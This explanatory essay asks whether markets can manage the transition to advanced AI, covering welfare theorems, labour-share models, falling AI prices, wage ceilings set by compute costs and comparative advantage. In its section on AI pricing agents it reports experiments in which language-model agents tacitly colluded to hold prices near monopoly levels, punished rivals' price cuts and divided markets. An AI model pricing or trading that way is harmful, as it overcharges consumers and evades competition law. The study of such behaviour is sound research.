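# Can Markets Be Relied On to Make the Transition to Advanced AI Go Well?

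## What relying on markets means and what economic theory promises

Relying on markets for the transition to advanced AI (AI that can do most or all paid work) means leaving the main decisions to private buyers and sellers. Developers, the companies that train the most capable models, choose what to build and how carefully to build it. Employers choose which work to automate, and customers choose what to pay for. Governments enforce contracts and property rights, but nobody directs the transition as a whole. Defenders expect competition to spread the gains and punish careless companies. Critics answer that markets have served most people because producers needed their labour, and that advanced AI may end that need.

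### The claim at its strongest

A law firm that uses AI to draft contracts at a tenth of the old cost would like to keep the saving as profit. But if its rivals can rent the same AI, even firms that care only about profit will keep undercutting each other to win clients, until most of the saving has gone to the clients.

The economist John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution uses history to make the case for markets. In a Cato Institute podcast, Bourne and Cochrane discuss the British textile industry of the early 1800s, where skilled weavers lost wages to the power loom while cloth became cheap and total employment grew. Cochrane adds that AI could shrink the size a firm needs to be, since a two-person company could automate its legal and personnel work and compete with an established one. He doesn't claim that nobody loses, but he compares markets with the alternative. He argues that governments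 that try to manage a technology in advance mostly slow it down to protect somebody, and that large companies tend to welcome rules that keep out new rivals. So he puts the burden of proof on the regulator, who should document a market failure, show how a rule would fix it, and consider how the rule itself might fail.

Defenders of markets extend the argument to safety. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* argues that users put pressure on developers by leaving when a product harms them, which it calls "regulation by consent, not compulsion". This is plausible when the injured person is the customer or the injury is public enough to embarrass the company, but the argument is much weaker when a stranger bears the harm.

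All this rests on a theory of what prices do. Suppose a fire closes a factory that makes memory chips, and the price of renting compute (the chips and machine time that AI systems run on) goes up. An advertising agency postpones a job that can wait, while a hospital that needs its scans read tonight pays the higher rate. A chip maker on another continent adds a night shift because extra output now earns more. None of them has heard about the fire, but the new price gives each of them the information they need and a reason to act on it. Friedrich Hayek built his case against central planning on this point in the 1940s. He argued that the relevant knowledge is spread across millions of people and that no planning office can collect it.

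AI may weaken Hayek's argument. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* describes a chapter by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig on local knowledge that AI can extract and process at scale. If AI can do this with enough knowledge, central decisions could become more efficient than decentralised ones. This is a theoretical possibility so far. The central planner could be a government or a sufficiently large company.

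### The welfare theorems

Economists describe precisely what competitive markets achieve with two theorems, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu put into modern form in the early 1950s. Both concern a competitive equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply equals demand in every market. The first welfare theorem states that, under certain conditions, every such equilibrium is efficient. This means that there is no possible Pareto improvement, a change that would make someone better off and no one worse off.

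The proof starts with a different distribution of goods that one person prefers and that leaves nobody else worse off. At market prices, that person could not have afforded their new bundle, or they would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least what they now spend. Together, the new bundles therefore cost more than the economy's entire income. But firms already produce the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the economy cannot supply these bundles.

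Each step leans on a condition:

- Markets must be complete, so that people can trade everything they care about, including protection against future events. A paralegal can't buy a policy that pays out if AI halves the wages of paralegals.
- There must be no externalities, costs or benefits that fall on people outside the transaction and so are missing from its price. The victim of a cyberattack that someone carries out with an AI model is usually neither the model's buyer nor its seller.
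- Nobody may have market power, the ability to hold a price above cost because rivals are few or weak.
- Buyers must know what they are buying, which is hard when even the developer cannot predict how a model behaves in rare cases.
- Somebody must enforce property rights and contracts.

A market failure is a breakdown in one of these conditions. Cochrane himself gives a reason to doubt the condition about market power. He describes AI as a business with an enormous fixed cost and a low cost for each further use, in which a model that took $100 billion of investment may be out of date within about six months. A seller who charged only the cost of each further use, as perfect competition requires, would never earn back the cost of training.

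Even when every condition holds, efficiency is a modest standard. Suppose Ada owns every data centre, robot and field in a small economy, and together they produce 100 units of food. Ben owns only his ability to work, which nobody will pay for. Ada eats or stores all 100 units, and Ben has nothing. This outcome is efficient because giving Ben any food would mean taking it from Ada. An equal split would also be efficient, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer it. No market has failed, so by Cochrane's test there is nothing to correct.

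The second welfare theorem addresses Ben's problem in theory. Under the theorem, markets can reach any efficient outcome, including the equal split, if someone first redistributes ownership in the right way and then lets people trade. This requires, roughly, that production has no large economies of scale. The transfers also must not depend on how people behave afterwards, or they would distort behaviour, and somebody with political authority has to make them. The theorem therefore supports using markets to run an economy after a society has settled who owns what, but it doesn't show that markets will settle ownership well.

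### Labour, capital and the labour share

Most people have escaped Ben's position because they own something needed for production. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* defines labour as human mental and physical effort. Capital is the other, non-human inputs, such as factories, data centres and money. The labour share is the part of national income paid for work, and the capital share is the rest, which goes to owners of assets. An input is a complement to labour if more of it makes workers more valuable, and a substitute if it replaces them.

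A production function is a formula for how much output an economy gets from its inputs. A common one is

Y = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is output, K capital, L labour, and a the weight of capital in production. The number ρ fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily capital replaces labour. If competition pays each input the value of what its last unit adds, the ratio of the capital share to the labour share is

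(a/(1 − a)) · (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

When σ is above 1, the exponent is positive, so accumulating capital lowers the labour share. When σ is below 1, the labour share rises because capital becomes abundant relative to the workers still needed to use it. The table shows the effect in an economy where labour starts with 60% of income and capital grows tenfold while the workforce stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Labour share afterwards | Wage |
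|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 94% | 2.4 times |
| 1 | 2.5 times | 60% | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 3.5 times | 32% | 1.9 times |
| Perfect substitutes | 4.6 times | 13% | unchanged |

Workers' share of income can fall while their wages rise. With an elasticity of 2, their share drops by almost half while their pay nearly doubles. But the formula holds the parameter *a* constant. Automation in the ordinary sense, where machines take over tasks that only people could do, raises *a* and can lower wages.

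Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, note that industrialised countries have long had a fairly stable labour share of income and steady growth in output per person. They count AI as transformative if it breaks either pattern. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models a more extreme case, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he assumes makes all economically valuable work feasible with compute. He derives an economy in which output is a simple sum of contributions from compute and labour, as in the table's last row. Wages then settle at the value of the compute needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income goes to zero.

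### Kulveit's objection to the models

All such models reduce the world to a handful of variables. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that most economic writing about advanced AI goes wrong at this step. He grants that the mathematics is usually right, but argues that authors make some assumptions without noticing, because those assumptions are so natural in a human economy.

Economic models assume that people do all the consuming, which may not hold if AI systems come to own capital and spend it on their own goals. They also assume that people's preferences are fairly stable and serve their own interests. Kulveit gives the example of a five-year-old, whose parents can change what she wants by persuading her, pointing out consequences, or just showing her something new. Far more capable AIs might be able to influence adults in the same way. Models also assume secure property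 and a state willing and able to enforce it. They assume that the competitors in a market can be counted, though AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge. Finally, they separate capital from labour. That works for tractors, which make few decisions, and for people, whom nobody can own or quickly multiply. AI might not fit either category, because it could learn and decide as workers do while its owners reproduce it like machinery.

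Some assumptions also conflict. According to the argument from comparative advantage, people keep paid work even alongside better machines. This depends on machine time being scarce, but Kulveit finds that some economists make the argument while also assuming that anyone can replicate the AI.

To show how such gaps compound, he supposes that an analysis rests on ten assumptions, each 60% likely to be right and each able to reverse the result if wrong. The chance that all ten are right is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

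The figure is useful as a warning but is a poor estimate, because multiplying the probabilities is legitimate only if the assumptions are independent, and several of Kulveit's are not. If AIs own capital and consume, for example, property and the line between capital and labour also look different. If all ten assumptions held or failed together, the chance of all of them holding would be 60%. If they formed three independent clusters, each holding or failing as a whole, it would be about 22%. Dependence can also lower the chance. If two assumptions contradict each other, as he alleges of comparative advantage, they cannot both hold. A failed assumption also need not overturn every conclusion, and a conclusion can survive the failure of the argument that first led to it, so an analyst has to ask which assumptions a particular forecast uses.

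A sympathetic reader replied to Kulveit's essay by asking for a model whose conclusions fail once AIs become consumers or influence what people want. Neither possibility seemed to the reader to undercut forecasts of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share. Kulveit cited Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* and Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, whose central assumptions he thought very unlikely, and named Korinek as an economist who avoids the mistake.

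The reader seems to be right about the labour share. In Restrepo's model, it falls because compute can do the work and keeps accumulating, regardless of who buys the output. Kulveit's objection applies to the further conclusion that people will be fine because they will own shares, or because firms will still compete to please them. That conclusion assumes secure property, stable preferences and human customers.

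Economists have begun to fill some of the gaps. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's edited volume includes chapters by Hadfield and Koh on AI agents as independent market participants and by Athey and Morton on the concentration of market power. But the habit Kulveit complains of is real. In a draft essay, *Taking AGI Literally*, Tom Cunningham (2026) admits that in two years of work on the economics of AI he never really asked what would follow if computers could do everything people can.

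### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 Cunningham, a researcher at METR, which measures AI capabilities, and the volume's three editors published a joint statement. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced more than 200 initial signers, 16 of them Nobel laureates. Two days later Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) put the number near 2,000. Paul Krugman and Acemoglu signed, and so, more surprisingly, did Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok. In *This is something*, their fellow free-market economist David Henderson expressed disappointment that they had. Executives of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, and Korinek himself is on leave at Anthropic. Cochrane suspects the companies of self-interest, since talk of AI's immense power attracts investors and regulation deters competitors.

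The signers of the 88-word text agree that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They list large-scale job losses among the risks and higher living standards among the opportunities. They call for work to understand the economics, and for institutions to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

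The statement names no policy, no market failure, and nobody to do the steering. A signature is therefore weak evidence of the signatory's views on markets. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed to oppose "letting market forces play out". Acemoglu, who helped revise the text, wants developers to turn away from AGI, which he regards as a programme for displacing workers. Cowen and Tabarrok are very unlikely to have meant the same thing as either man by signing. The statement also does not record a common forecast about jobs. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal survey from the month before, in which eight of 16 leading economists expected no net change in employment from AI, five expected net losses and three expected net growth.

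The economics writer Noah Smith refused to sign. In *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, he argues that steering is close to impossible because inventors cannot know whether a general technology will complement or replace workers. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace human radiologists within a few years, but their hiring and pay then boomed. His mistake is a reason to doubt anyone who claims to foresee the effects of a particular system. It is weaker evidence about advanced AI, which by definition could do most of a radiologist's job and most of the jobs a radiologist might move to.

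Brynjolfsson's longtime co-author Andrew McAfee also declined to sign. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he objects to building guardrails before anyone knows the harms, and rewrites the letter's last sentence to ask only for the ability to respond quickly once they appear. Korinek's answer, in the Stanford release, is that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

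## Whether competition passes the gains from AI on to buyers

Falling prices are the best-documented part of the case for markets. One example is the law firms that undercut each other until their clients had most of the saving. To see how far this can go, suppose translation agencies charge $100 for a contract, and one of them cuts its cost to $10, paying $6 for AI and $4 for a person to check the result. It can charge $95 and keep $85 on each job until its rivals rent the same AI. After that, an agency can gain by cutting its price as long as it still charges more than $10, because it earns something on each customer it wins. By the time the price reaches $12, customers save $88 on each contract.

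Some people who never bought translations at $100 gain when the price falls to $12. A charity that valued a translation at $30 used to go without one, but now it buys one and is $18 better off. Economists call the difference between the most a buyer would have paid and what the buyer does pay consumer surplus. Company revenue doesn't include this surplus, and may even fall while the surplus grows.

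All of this requires that the rivals can get the AI on similar terms. If only one developer sells it, that developer can raise its price from $6 to $90. Even if the agencies compete as fiercely as before, they then have to charge nearly $100 again, and the developer keeps the saving. A chip maker without rivals could do the same to the developer. Firms at the stage of the supply chain with the least competition tend to keep the gain, so how much reaches buyers depends heavily on how hard developers and their suppliers compete.

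### How fast the price of AI has fallen

Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, recorded how the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given test score changed over time. The table shows models that each became the cheapest to match GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions.

| Released | Model | Developer | Price per million tokens | Score |
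|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | Mistral | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Google | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | Microsoft | $0.12 | 53% |

The price fell about 300-fold in 21 months, and five companies had the lowest price at different times. Epoch AI's fitted trend for this milestone is a 40-fold fall per year. Across six tests and several milestones, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year. The fastest falls were also the most recent, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would last.

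An answer can become more expensive even as the price per token falls, because newer "reasoning" models write out long chains of working before they reply, and the customer pays for all of it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the cost of running a whole test by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by their price at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best value. The fall was only about half as fast when the analysis included models that a cheaper and better rival had already overtaken.

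Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate competition from technical progress. Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so hosts can't charge much above cost, and falling prices for these models should mostly reflect falling costs. Prices of closed models, which only their developers control, fell slightly faster, and they attribute the difference to shrinking profit margins. They estimate that algorithms improved about 3-fold a year, which lowered prices more than either cheaper hardware or thinner margins did.

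Competition still mattered, because a developer without rivals would have kept much of the cost saving for itself. If the costs of closed and open models fell at similar rates, closed developers passed on at least as much of the saving as developers in the highly competitive market for open models did. Epoch AI also takes the price falls as a sign of both a more competitive market and large gains in efficiency.

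Open models also limit how long a leading developer can charge a premium. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the frontier by a few months to a year. In November 2025 open models offered the best value in the cheap and middle ranges of the market, while closed models led at the top. The developer of a new capability can therefore charge well above running costs until others catch up, somewhat as if it held a short patent. This is good for buyers as long as the lag stays short, but the lag could grow if leading developers used their own AI to speed up research and kept the results to themselves.

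### Why the estimates differ

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline. Zhu combined 4,605 test scores into a single scale of capability and measured how the list price per token changed for models at the same level. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. A 10-fold fall would be a drop of 90%.

Much of the gap comes from which models each study counts. Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues track the models that offer the best value. Zhu's index gives equal weight to every listing in its sample, including overpriced models that few people use. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu found that prices fell 7-fold in a year with equal weights and 21-fold when popular models were given more weight. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but it suggests that the price of the typical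 purchase fell faster than the price of the typical model.

The result also depends on the period and the choice of tests. Zhu's index did not fall at all between January and July 2026. Six of the ten tests that link models on the scale showed signs that their questions had been in newer models' training data. Dropping those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but in one version of the calculation the annual fall shrank from 59% to 32%. The price index depends on the size of the measured gaps between models, which can change even when the ranking does not.

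Zhu found that a customer who stayed with the same model saw its price drop by only about 7% a year. Half of the whole decline came in February and September 2025, as models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini entered the sample. Developers rarely cut the price of an old model by much. Instead, they or their rivals release a better one at a similar price, so buyers have to switch models to get most of the gain. A programmer can do that in an afternoon, but a hospital that spent a year approving one model for clinical use cannot switch as quickly.

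Customers ultimately want finished work, and the evidence on its price is less settled. The first version of Zhu's paper included a result on the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew that result in November 2026. Of the three series in the revised paper, two rise and one falls, but none differs clearly from no change, mainly because Zhu had to apply token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to every earlier month. In September 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate by David Roodman that AI is getting 13 times cheaper each year. As Zhu describes it, Roodman's method takes the cheapest route to a given level of performance across models, settings and token budgets. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models on these cheapest routes, so they can neither confirm nor refute Roodman's estimate.

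Costs have risen, however, for a buyer who always wants the strongest model. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running frontier models on their tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. The cost gap between cheap and strong models is very wide on long computer tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports a cost per solved task of $19 for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 and $838 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Most of Astra's cost comes from failed tasks, which the customer also pays for. Astra cost an average of $101 on a task it solved and $664 on one it didn't.

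High costs at the frontier need not last. In a discussion of inference costs, Epoch AI argues that the price of reaching any given capability keeps falling after someone first reaches it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the length of task that AI can complete still doubled about every three months under strict cost limits that ruled out some models. It warns that AI may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make the result look better than it is. Buyers who can wait a year or so seem to get most of the benefit. But in markets where firms compete on having the best AI, such as finance or cyber defence, waiting may cost a firm more than paying extra for frontier AI.

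None of these studies measures consumer surplus, but a fall in price gives a minimum for how much buyers gain. After a 40% fall, a company that spent $10,000 a month on AI can buy the same service for $6,000. It gains at least $4,000 a month, and more if the lower price makes new uses worthwhile. To measure the full surplus, an economist would need to find out what buyers would have been willing to pay, for instance by offering people money to give up a service for a month. Even then, the economist could easily miss some of the gain or count it twice, since a company may pass its saving on AI to its own customers through lower prices.

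### Where sellers can keep the gain

The high fixed cost that Cochrane describes gives large developers an advantage over small ones. Suppose training costs $10 billion and running the model costs $1 per million tokens. A developer that sells 5 billion units of a million tokens each must recover $2 of training cost per unit, so it breaks even at $3. A rival that spends as much on training but sells a fifth as many units breaks even at $11. The larger developer can charge $8 and make a large profit while the smaller one loses money, so fierce competition in this kind of market can leave few competitors.

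In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) expects this problem to grow with AGI, which he defines as AI that performs intellectual tasks at or above the human level across domains. Developing AGI takes enormous amounts of compute and data, as well as rare talent. He warns that one company or a small group could come to dominate the AGI market and extend its power across most of the economy.

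The cost of staying at the frontier has risen. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Some of that spending goes to serving customers and grows with sales, so not all of it is a fixed cost. Even so, a newcomer hoping to match the leaders needs far more money than it would have three years earlier.

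Below the frontier, the market looks much more open. Zhu's panel contains 3,208 models from 86 providers, although some of those providers may not have trained the models they sell. This part of the market still falls short of perfect competition. Zhu cites work by Demirer and colleagues that found wide price differences between models of comparable capability. Some of the differences may reflect speed, reliability or trust, which test scores don't measure, and some probably persist because customers haven't compared prices.

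A shortage of chips also weakens price competition, because a developer with no spare computing capacity has little reason to cut its price when it couldn't serve the customers it won. The price of compute rises until demand falls to match supply, and the chips' owners get the difference between that price and the cost of making and running them. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI, and a single chip cost tens of thousands of dollars.

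High prices also attract more supply. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. That was about 65% more chips than in the previous quarter, with twice the combined computing power. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If this growth continues, chip owners should find it harder to keep prices high. Chip scarcity or a shortage of new bargain models could help explain why Zhu's index stopped falling in early 2026, but the data don't separate the two.

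Cheap compute makes legal bills and plane tickets cheaper only if the companies that buy AI pass on their savings, and more and more of those companies may let AI set their prices.

### When AI agents set prices

Companies that agree to keep prices high are usually breaking the law, but AI agents may keep prices high without an agreement. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent was instructed to maximise long-run profit. It saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself. Nobody told it to cooperate or that its rival was an AI, and it could communicate with the rival only through its prices.

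If making one unit costs $1, firm 1's sales in a round are

q₁ = 100 · e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the 1 in the denominator stands for customers' option of buying nothing. A firm that lowers its price draws customers from its rival and from that option. From this formula one can work out two benchmarks. If each firm simply chose its best price for a single round, both would charge about $1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about $1.92. Moving from the competitive to the monopoly price cuts total sales from about 94 units to 73 and raises joint profit by roughly half.

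Fish and colleagues did 21 runs with each of two sets of instructions, and prices ended up above the competitive level with both. When told to avoid actions that undermine profitability, the agents earned close to monopoly profits and sometimes charged more than the monopoly price. Prices were lower when the instructions instead included a reminder that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. A manager could easily write either set without thinking about collusion, so a ban on instructions to collude would not have covered them.

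The agents' notes suggest why prices stayed up. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Because a few hundred sentences are weak evidence, Fish and colleagues tested directly whether the notes affected prices. They rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran it again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own for several rounds, a kind of punishment that can hold a human cartel together.

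The result also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and when the two firms used different pricing algorithms. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports a related pattern. In a simulation where firms choose how much of several goods to produce, the agents divided the market between them.

Real markets differ from the pricing experiment in ways that should help buyers. The experiment had no third company that could enter and undercut a $1.92 price on something that costs $1 to make. Its customers were a formula, so they could not bargain or organise. Real customers can, and they could also have AI agents of their own. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) studies this case in a simulated market, where agents for invented customers and businesses search, negotiate and make purchases. It measures how much buyers and sellers gain, and how easily someone can manipulate the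 agents. Buyers' agents that compare every offer would make it harder to overcharge a customer who dislikes shopping around. But they might also reveal each price cut to rivals at once. Companies would then have less reason to cut prices, because rivals could match a cut before it won many customers.

Some evidence suggests that the experiments matter outside the laboratory. Fish and colleagues note that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite Adams and colleagues, who found that markups, the gap between price and cost, grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This doesn't prove collusion, because a better pricing tool can also raise markups by finding customers who will pay more. Fish and colleagues also describe research by Han, Huffman and Liu in which human managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while weaker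 ones undercut their competitors and earned less. If the same holds for AI, more capable pricing agents could compete less on price. Tacit collusion between two firms is plausible, but these experiments provide much weaker evidence about markets with ten sellers and free entry.

### Cheap goods and the income to buy them

Even under perfect competition, households receive the gains through what they buy, so how much a household benefits depends on its purchases and its income. A household that earns and spends $4,000 a month might spend $800 on things AI makes much cheaper, such as software, tutoring and legal advice, and the other $3,200 on things like rent, food and energy. If the price of the first group falls by 90%, the household saves $720. This is a large gain, 18% of its income, but after a pay cut of more than 18% the household could no longer afford what it used to buy. Rent and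 food would also have to get cheaper to make up for a 50% pay cut, and rent depends partly on land, which AI cannot copy.

Competition among sellers can lower prices, but it does not provide income, and a household with no income gains nothing from a lower price unless the price reaches zero. Korinek similarly argues that if labour markets weaken, people will need another source of income for the benefits of AGI to be broad.

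## Whether people keep earning good wages when AI can do most work

Most households get their income from wages. The usual reason for expecting people to keep earning them is comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in producing something if they give up less of other things to produce it than anyone else would. David Ricardo made the idea famous in 1817 by using it to explain why a country can gain from trade even with a partner that is better at making everything.

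Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or teach 20 lessons, while a person can write one report or teach one lesson. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up five reports for each lesson it teaches, while the person gives up only one. The reports given up are the lesson's opportunity cost, meaning what the producer could have made by putting the time to its best other use. If the person teaches a lesson and trades it to the AI's owner for three reports, the person ends the hour with three reports instead of one, and the owner gets a lesson for three reports instead of five. Both are better off at any rate between one and five reports per lesson.

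All this assumes a fixed supply of AI-hours. Teaching reduces the number of reports the AI writes only because it can't do both at once. If its owner can start a second copy, the copy can teach while the original keeps writing, and a lesson then costs as much as the copy's time.

### How the price of compute caps wages

If an AI-hour rents for $2, twenty lessons cost $2 and one lesson costs $0.10. A customer who thinks the AI's lessons are as good as a person's won't pay a person more than that, so someone who teaches one lesson an hour earns at most $0.10 an hour. Writing reports would pay at most $0.02. If an AI-hour rents for $2,000 instead, the ceilings rise to $100 and $20. In general,

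highest hourly wage = price of an AI-hour × AI-hours needed to replace an hour of the person's work

Someone who works eight hours a day and needs $40 a day for food, housing and energy has to earn at least $5 an hour. If they teach, each hour of their work replaces a twentieth of an hour of AI work, so an employer would save money by using AI instead unless AI work costs at least $100 an hour.

Comparative advantage holds at all of these prices. At $2, the person is still better off teaching than writing reports, and still gains from trade, but doesn't earn a living. An hour's pay buys five reports at $2, just as it does at $2,000, because reports get cheaper along with lessons. If AI made food and housing cheaper at the same rate, even a wage of $0.10 an hour would buy as much of them as before. Workers are in trouble when the price of compute falls and the cost of living doesn't fall with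 it.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) includes the same ceiling on wages in its model of a whole economy, where firms buy whichever is cheaper, AI or the labour it can replace. During the transition, the wage of replaceable workers equals the price of AI. For now, the ceiling is very low for short translations and routine text, but much higher for long computer tasks, on which the strongest models can cost hundreds of dollars per successful completion.

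### Whether compute will stay scarce

Noah Smith, who refused to sign the economists' statement, made the best-known case for high wages in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything. But AI needs compute, which is limited at any moment, and people don't need any to work. In his example, an AI using a certain amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value in an hour of medicine or $2,000 in an hour of electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces only $200 an hour. Using the compute for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient. If AI makes the economy rich enough, Smith adds, customers will readily pay $2,000 for the appointment.

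The example depends on the compute being worth $2,000 elsewhere. If data centres can supply more of it at $50 an hour, AI does both jobs, and an hour of human work that is a fifth as productive as an hour of the AI's is worth at most $10.

When readers told Smith that compute would become this cheap, he replied that a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for AI, so its opportunity cost would keep rising however much compute there was. But the price of compute depends on the least valuable use that still gets some. As supply grows, buyers put compute to less valuable uses, and its price can fall even as the total value of AI rises. Water is cheap in rainy countries for the same reason, though nobody can live without it. In a version of Restrepo's model where a shortage of compute limits automation, the value of a unit of compute falls as more accumulates, then settles above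 zero. This supports Smith's claim that AI's time never becomes free, but not his claim that it keeps getting more valuable.

Smith also points out that compute is hard to produce. The cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, according to a rule of thumb called Rock's law. However, new factories have produced far more computing power than old ones, so computing got cheaper for decades even as factories got more expensive. The world's capacity to run AI agents is also growing fast, so the supply doesn't look fixed.

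Kulveit objects that AI can be copied, so wages could fall very low even if comparative advantage still holds. In Kulveit's example, if advanced AI replaced most workers as cheaply as current models replace people who write routine advertising copy, wages could be 10,000 times below the minimum wage.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, traces the disagreement to a conflict between two well-supported ideas in economics. When more workers arrive, people find new things for them to do, so labour keeps its value. When demand for a manufactured product grows, producers get better at making it and the price falls. An AI that could found companies, learn new trades and operate robots would be both a worker and a manufactured product. If both ideas hold, its time would stay valuable even as it got cheaper to produce, so companies would keep making more of it, and each expansion would lower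 the cost further and open up new work. Byrnes calls this a trilemma because an economist can't keep both ideas and also expect the market for AI to reach an equilibrium. He expects growth far beyond anything in economic history.

A price can balance supply and demand today even if both will be much larger next year, and economists often model prices that change over time like this. Shortages of chips or electricity could also slow the expansion, though Byrnes doubts they would last, because engineers can design around rare components and the human brain shows that intelligence can run on sugar, water and oxygen. Wages may not depend much on who is right, because competition pushes the price of an hour of AI work towards the cost of producing one more, whether growth is explosive or only fast. The ceiling on wages falls with that price unless a shortage lasts.

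### Work that only people can do

The ceiling applies only to work that AI can do. A hospital that automates diagnosis, billing and scheduling still can't treat more patients than its nurses can wash and lift, so automating those tasks makes the nurses more valuable.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, build a model on this idea. They divide all human work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do each one. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of one lowers the value of the others. The table applies their formula to an economy with three units of capital per unit of labour and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5.

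| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.65 | 96% |
| 50% | 3.0 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 70% | 3.9 | 1.40 | 36% |
| 75% or more | 4.0 | 1.00 | 25% |

Wages rise at first because machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Once more than half of tasks are automated, people crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, and their pay falls. From 75% on, not everybody is needed for the remaining tasks, so some people do the same work as machines and earn what machines earn. In this example, the wage is then back where it started, but less than half of its peak.

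Investment can delay the fall in wages. If capital grows from three units to nine, wages reach their lowest level when 90% of tasks are automated, rather than 75%. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and enough hard ones remain, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, as the brain's finite computing power suggests, machines eventually do everything and wages collapse no matter how much people save.

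They simulate four scenarios. When automation continues at a steady pace, output and wages grow about as they did in the past century. When machines can do all tasks within 20 years, or within five, output grows around ten times faster, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large part of cognitive work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages also collapse, then recover once investment has caught up, but households would still have to cover expenses such as mortgages in the meantime. Projections for the near future are milder. Even in the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, pay in cognitive occupations in 2030 is 11.5% below what it would be without AI.

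Smith accepts much of this. He reads Korinek and Suh's model as predicting a sudden but incomplete collapse in wages, in which people lose the premium for their skills but still earn something because their work saves machine time. He also notes that a good outcome depends on there still being a few tasks that only people can do.

### Work that people want a person to do

People may keep some jobs because customers or voters insist on a human. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there are enough of them, wages in their model keep growing even after machines could do everything. A parishioner who wants a human priest won't accept an AI instead, so the cost of compute doesn't limit the priest's wage.

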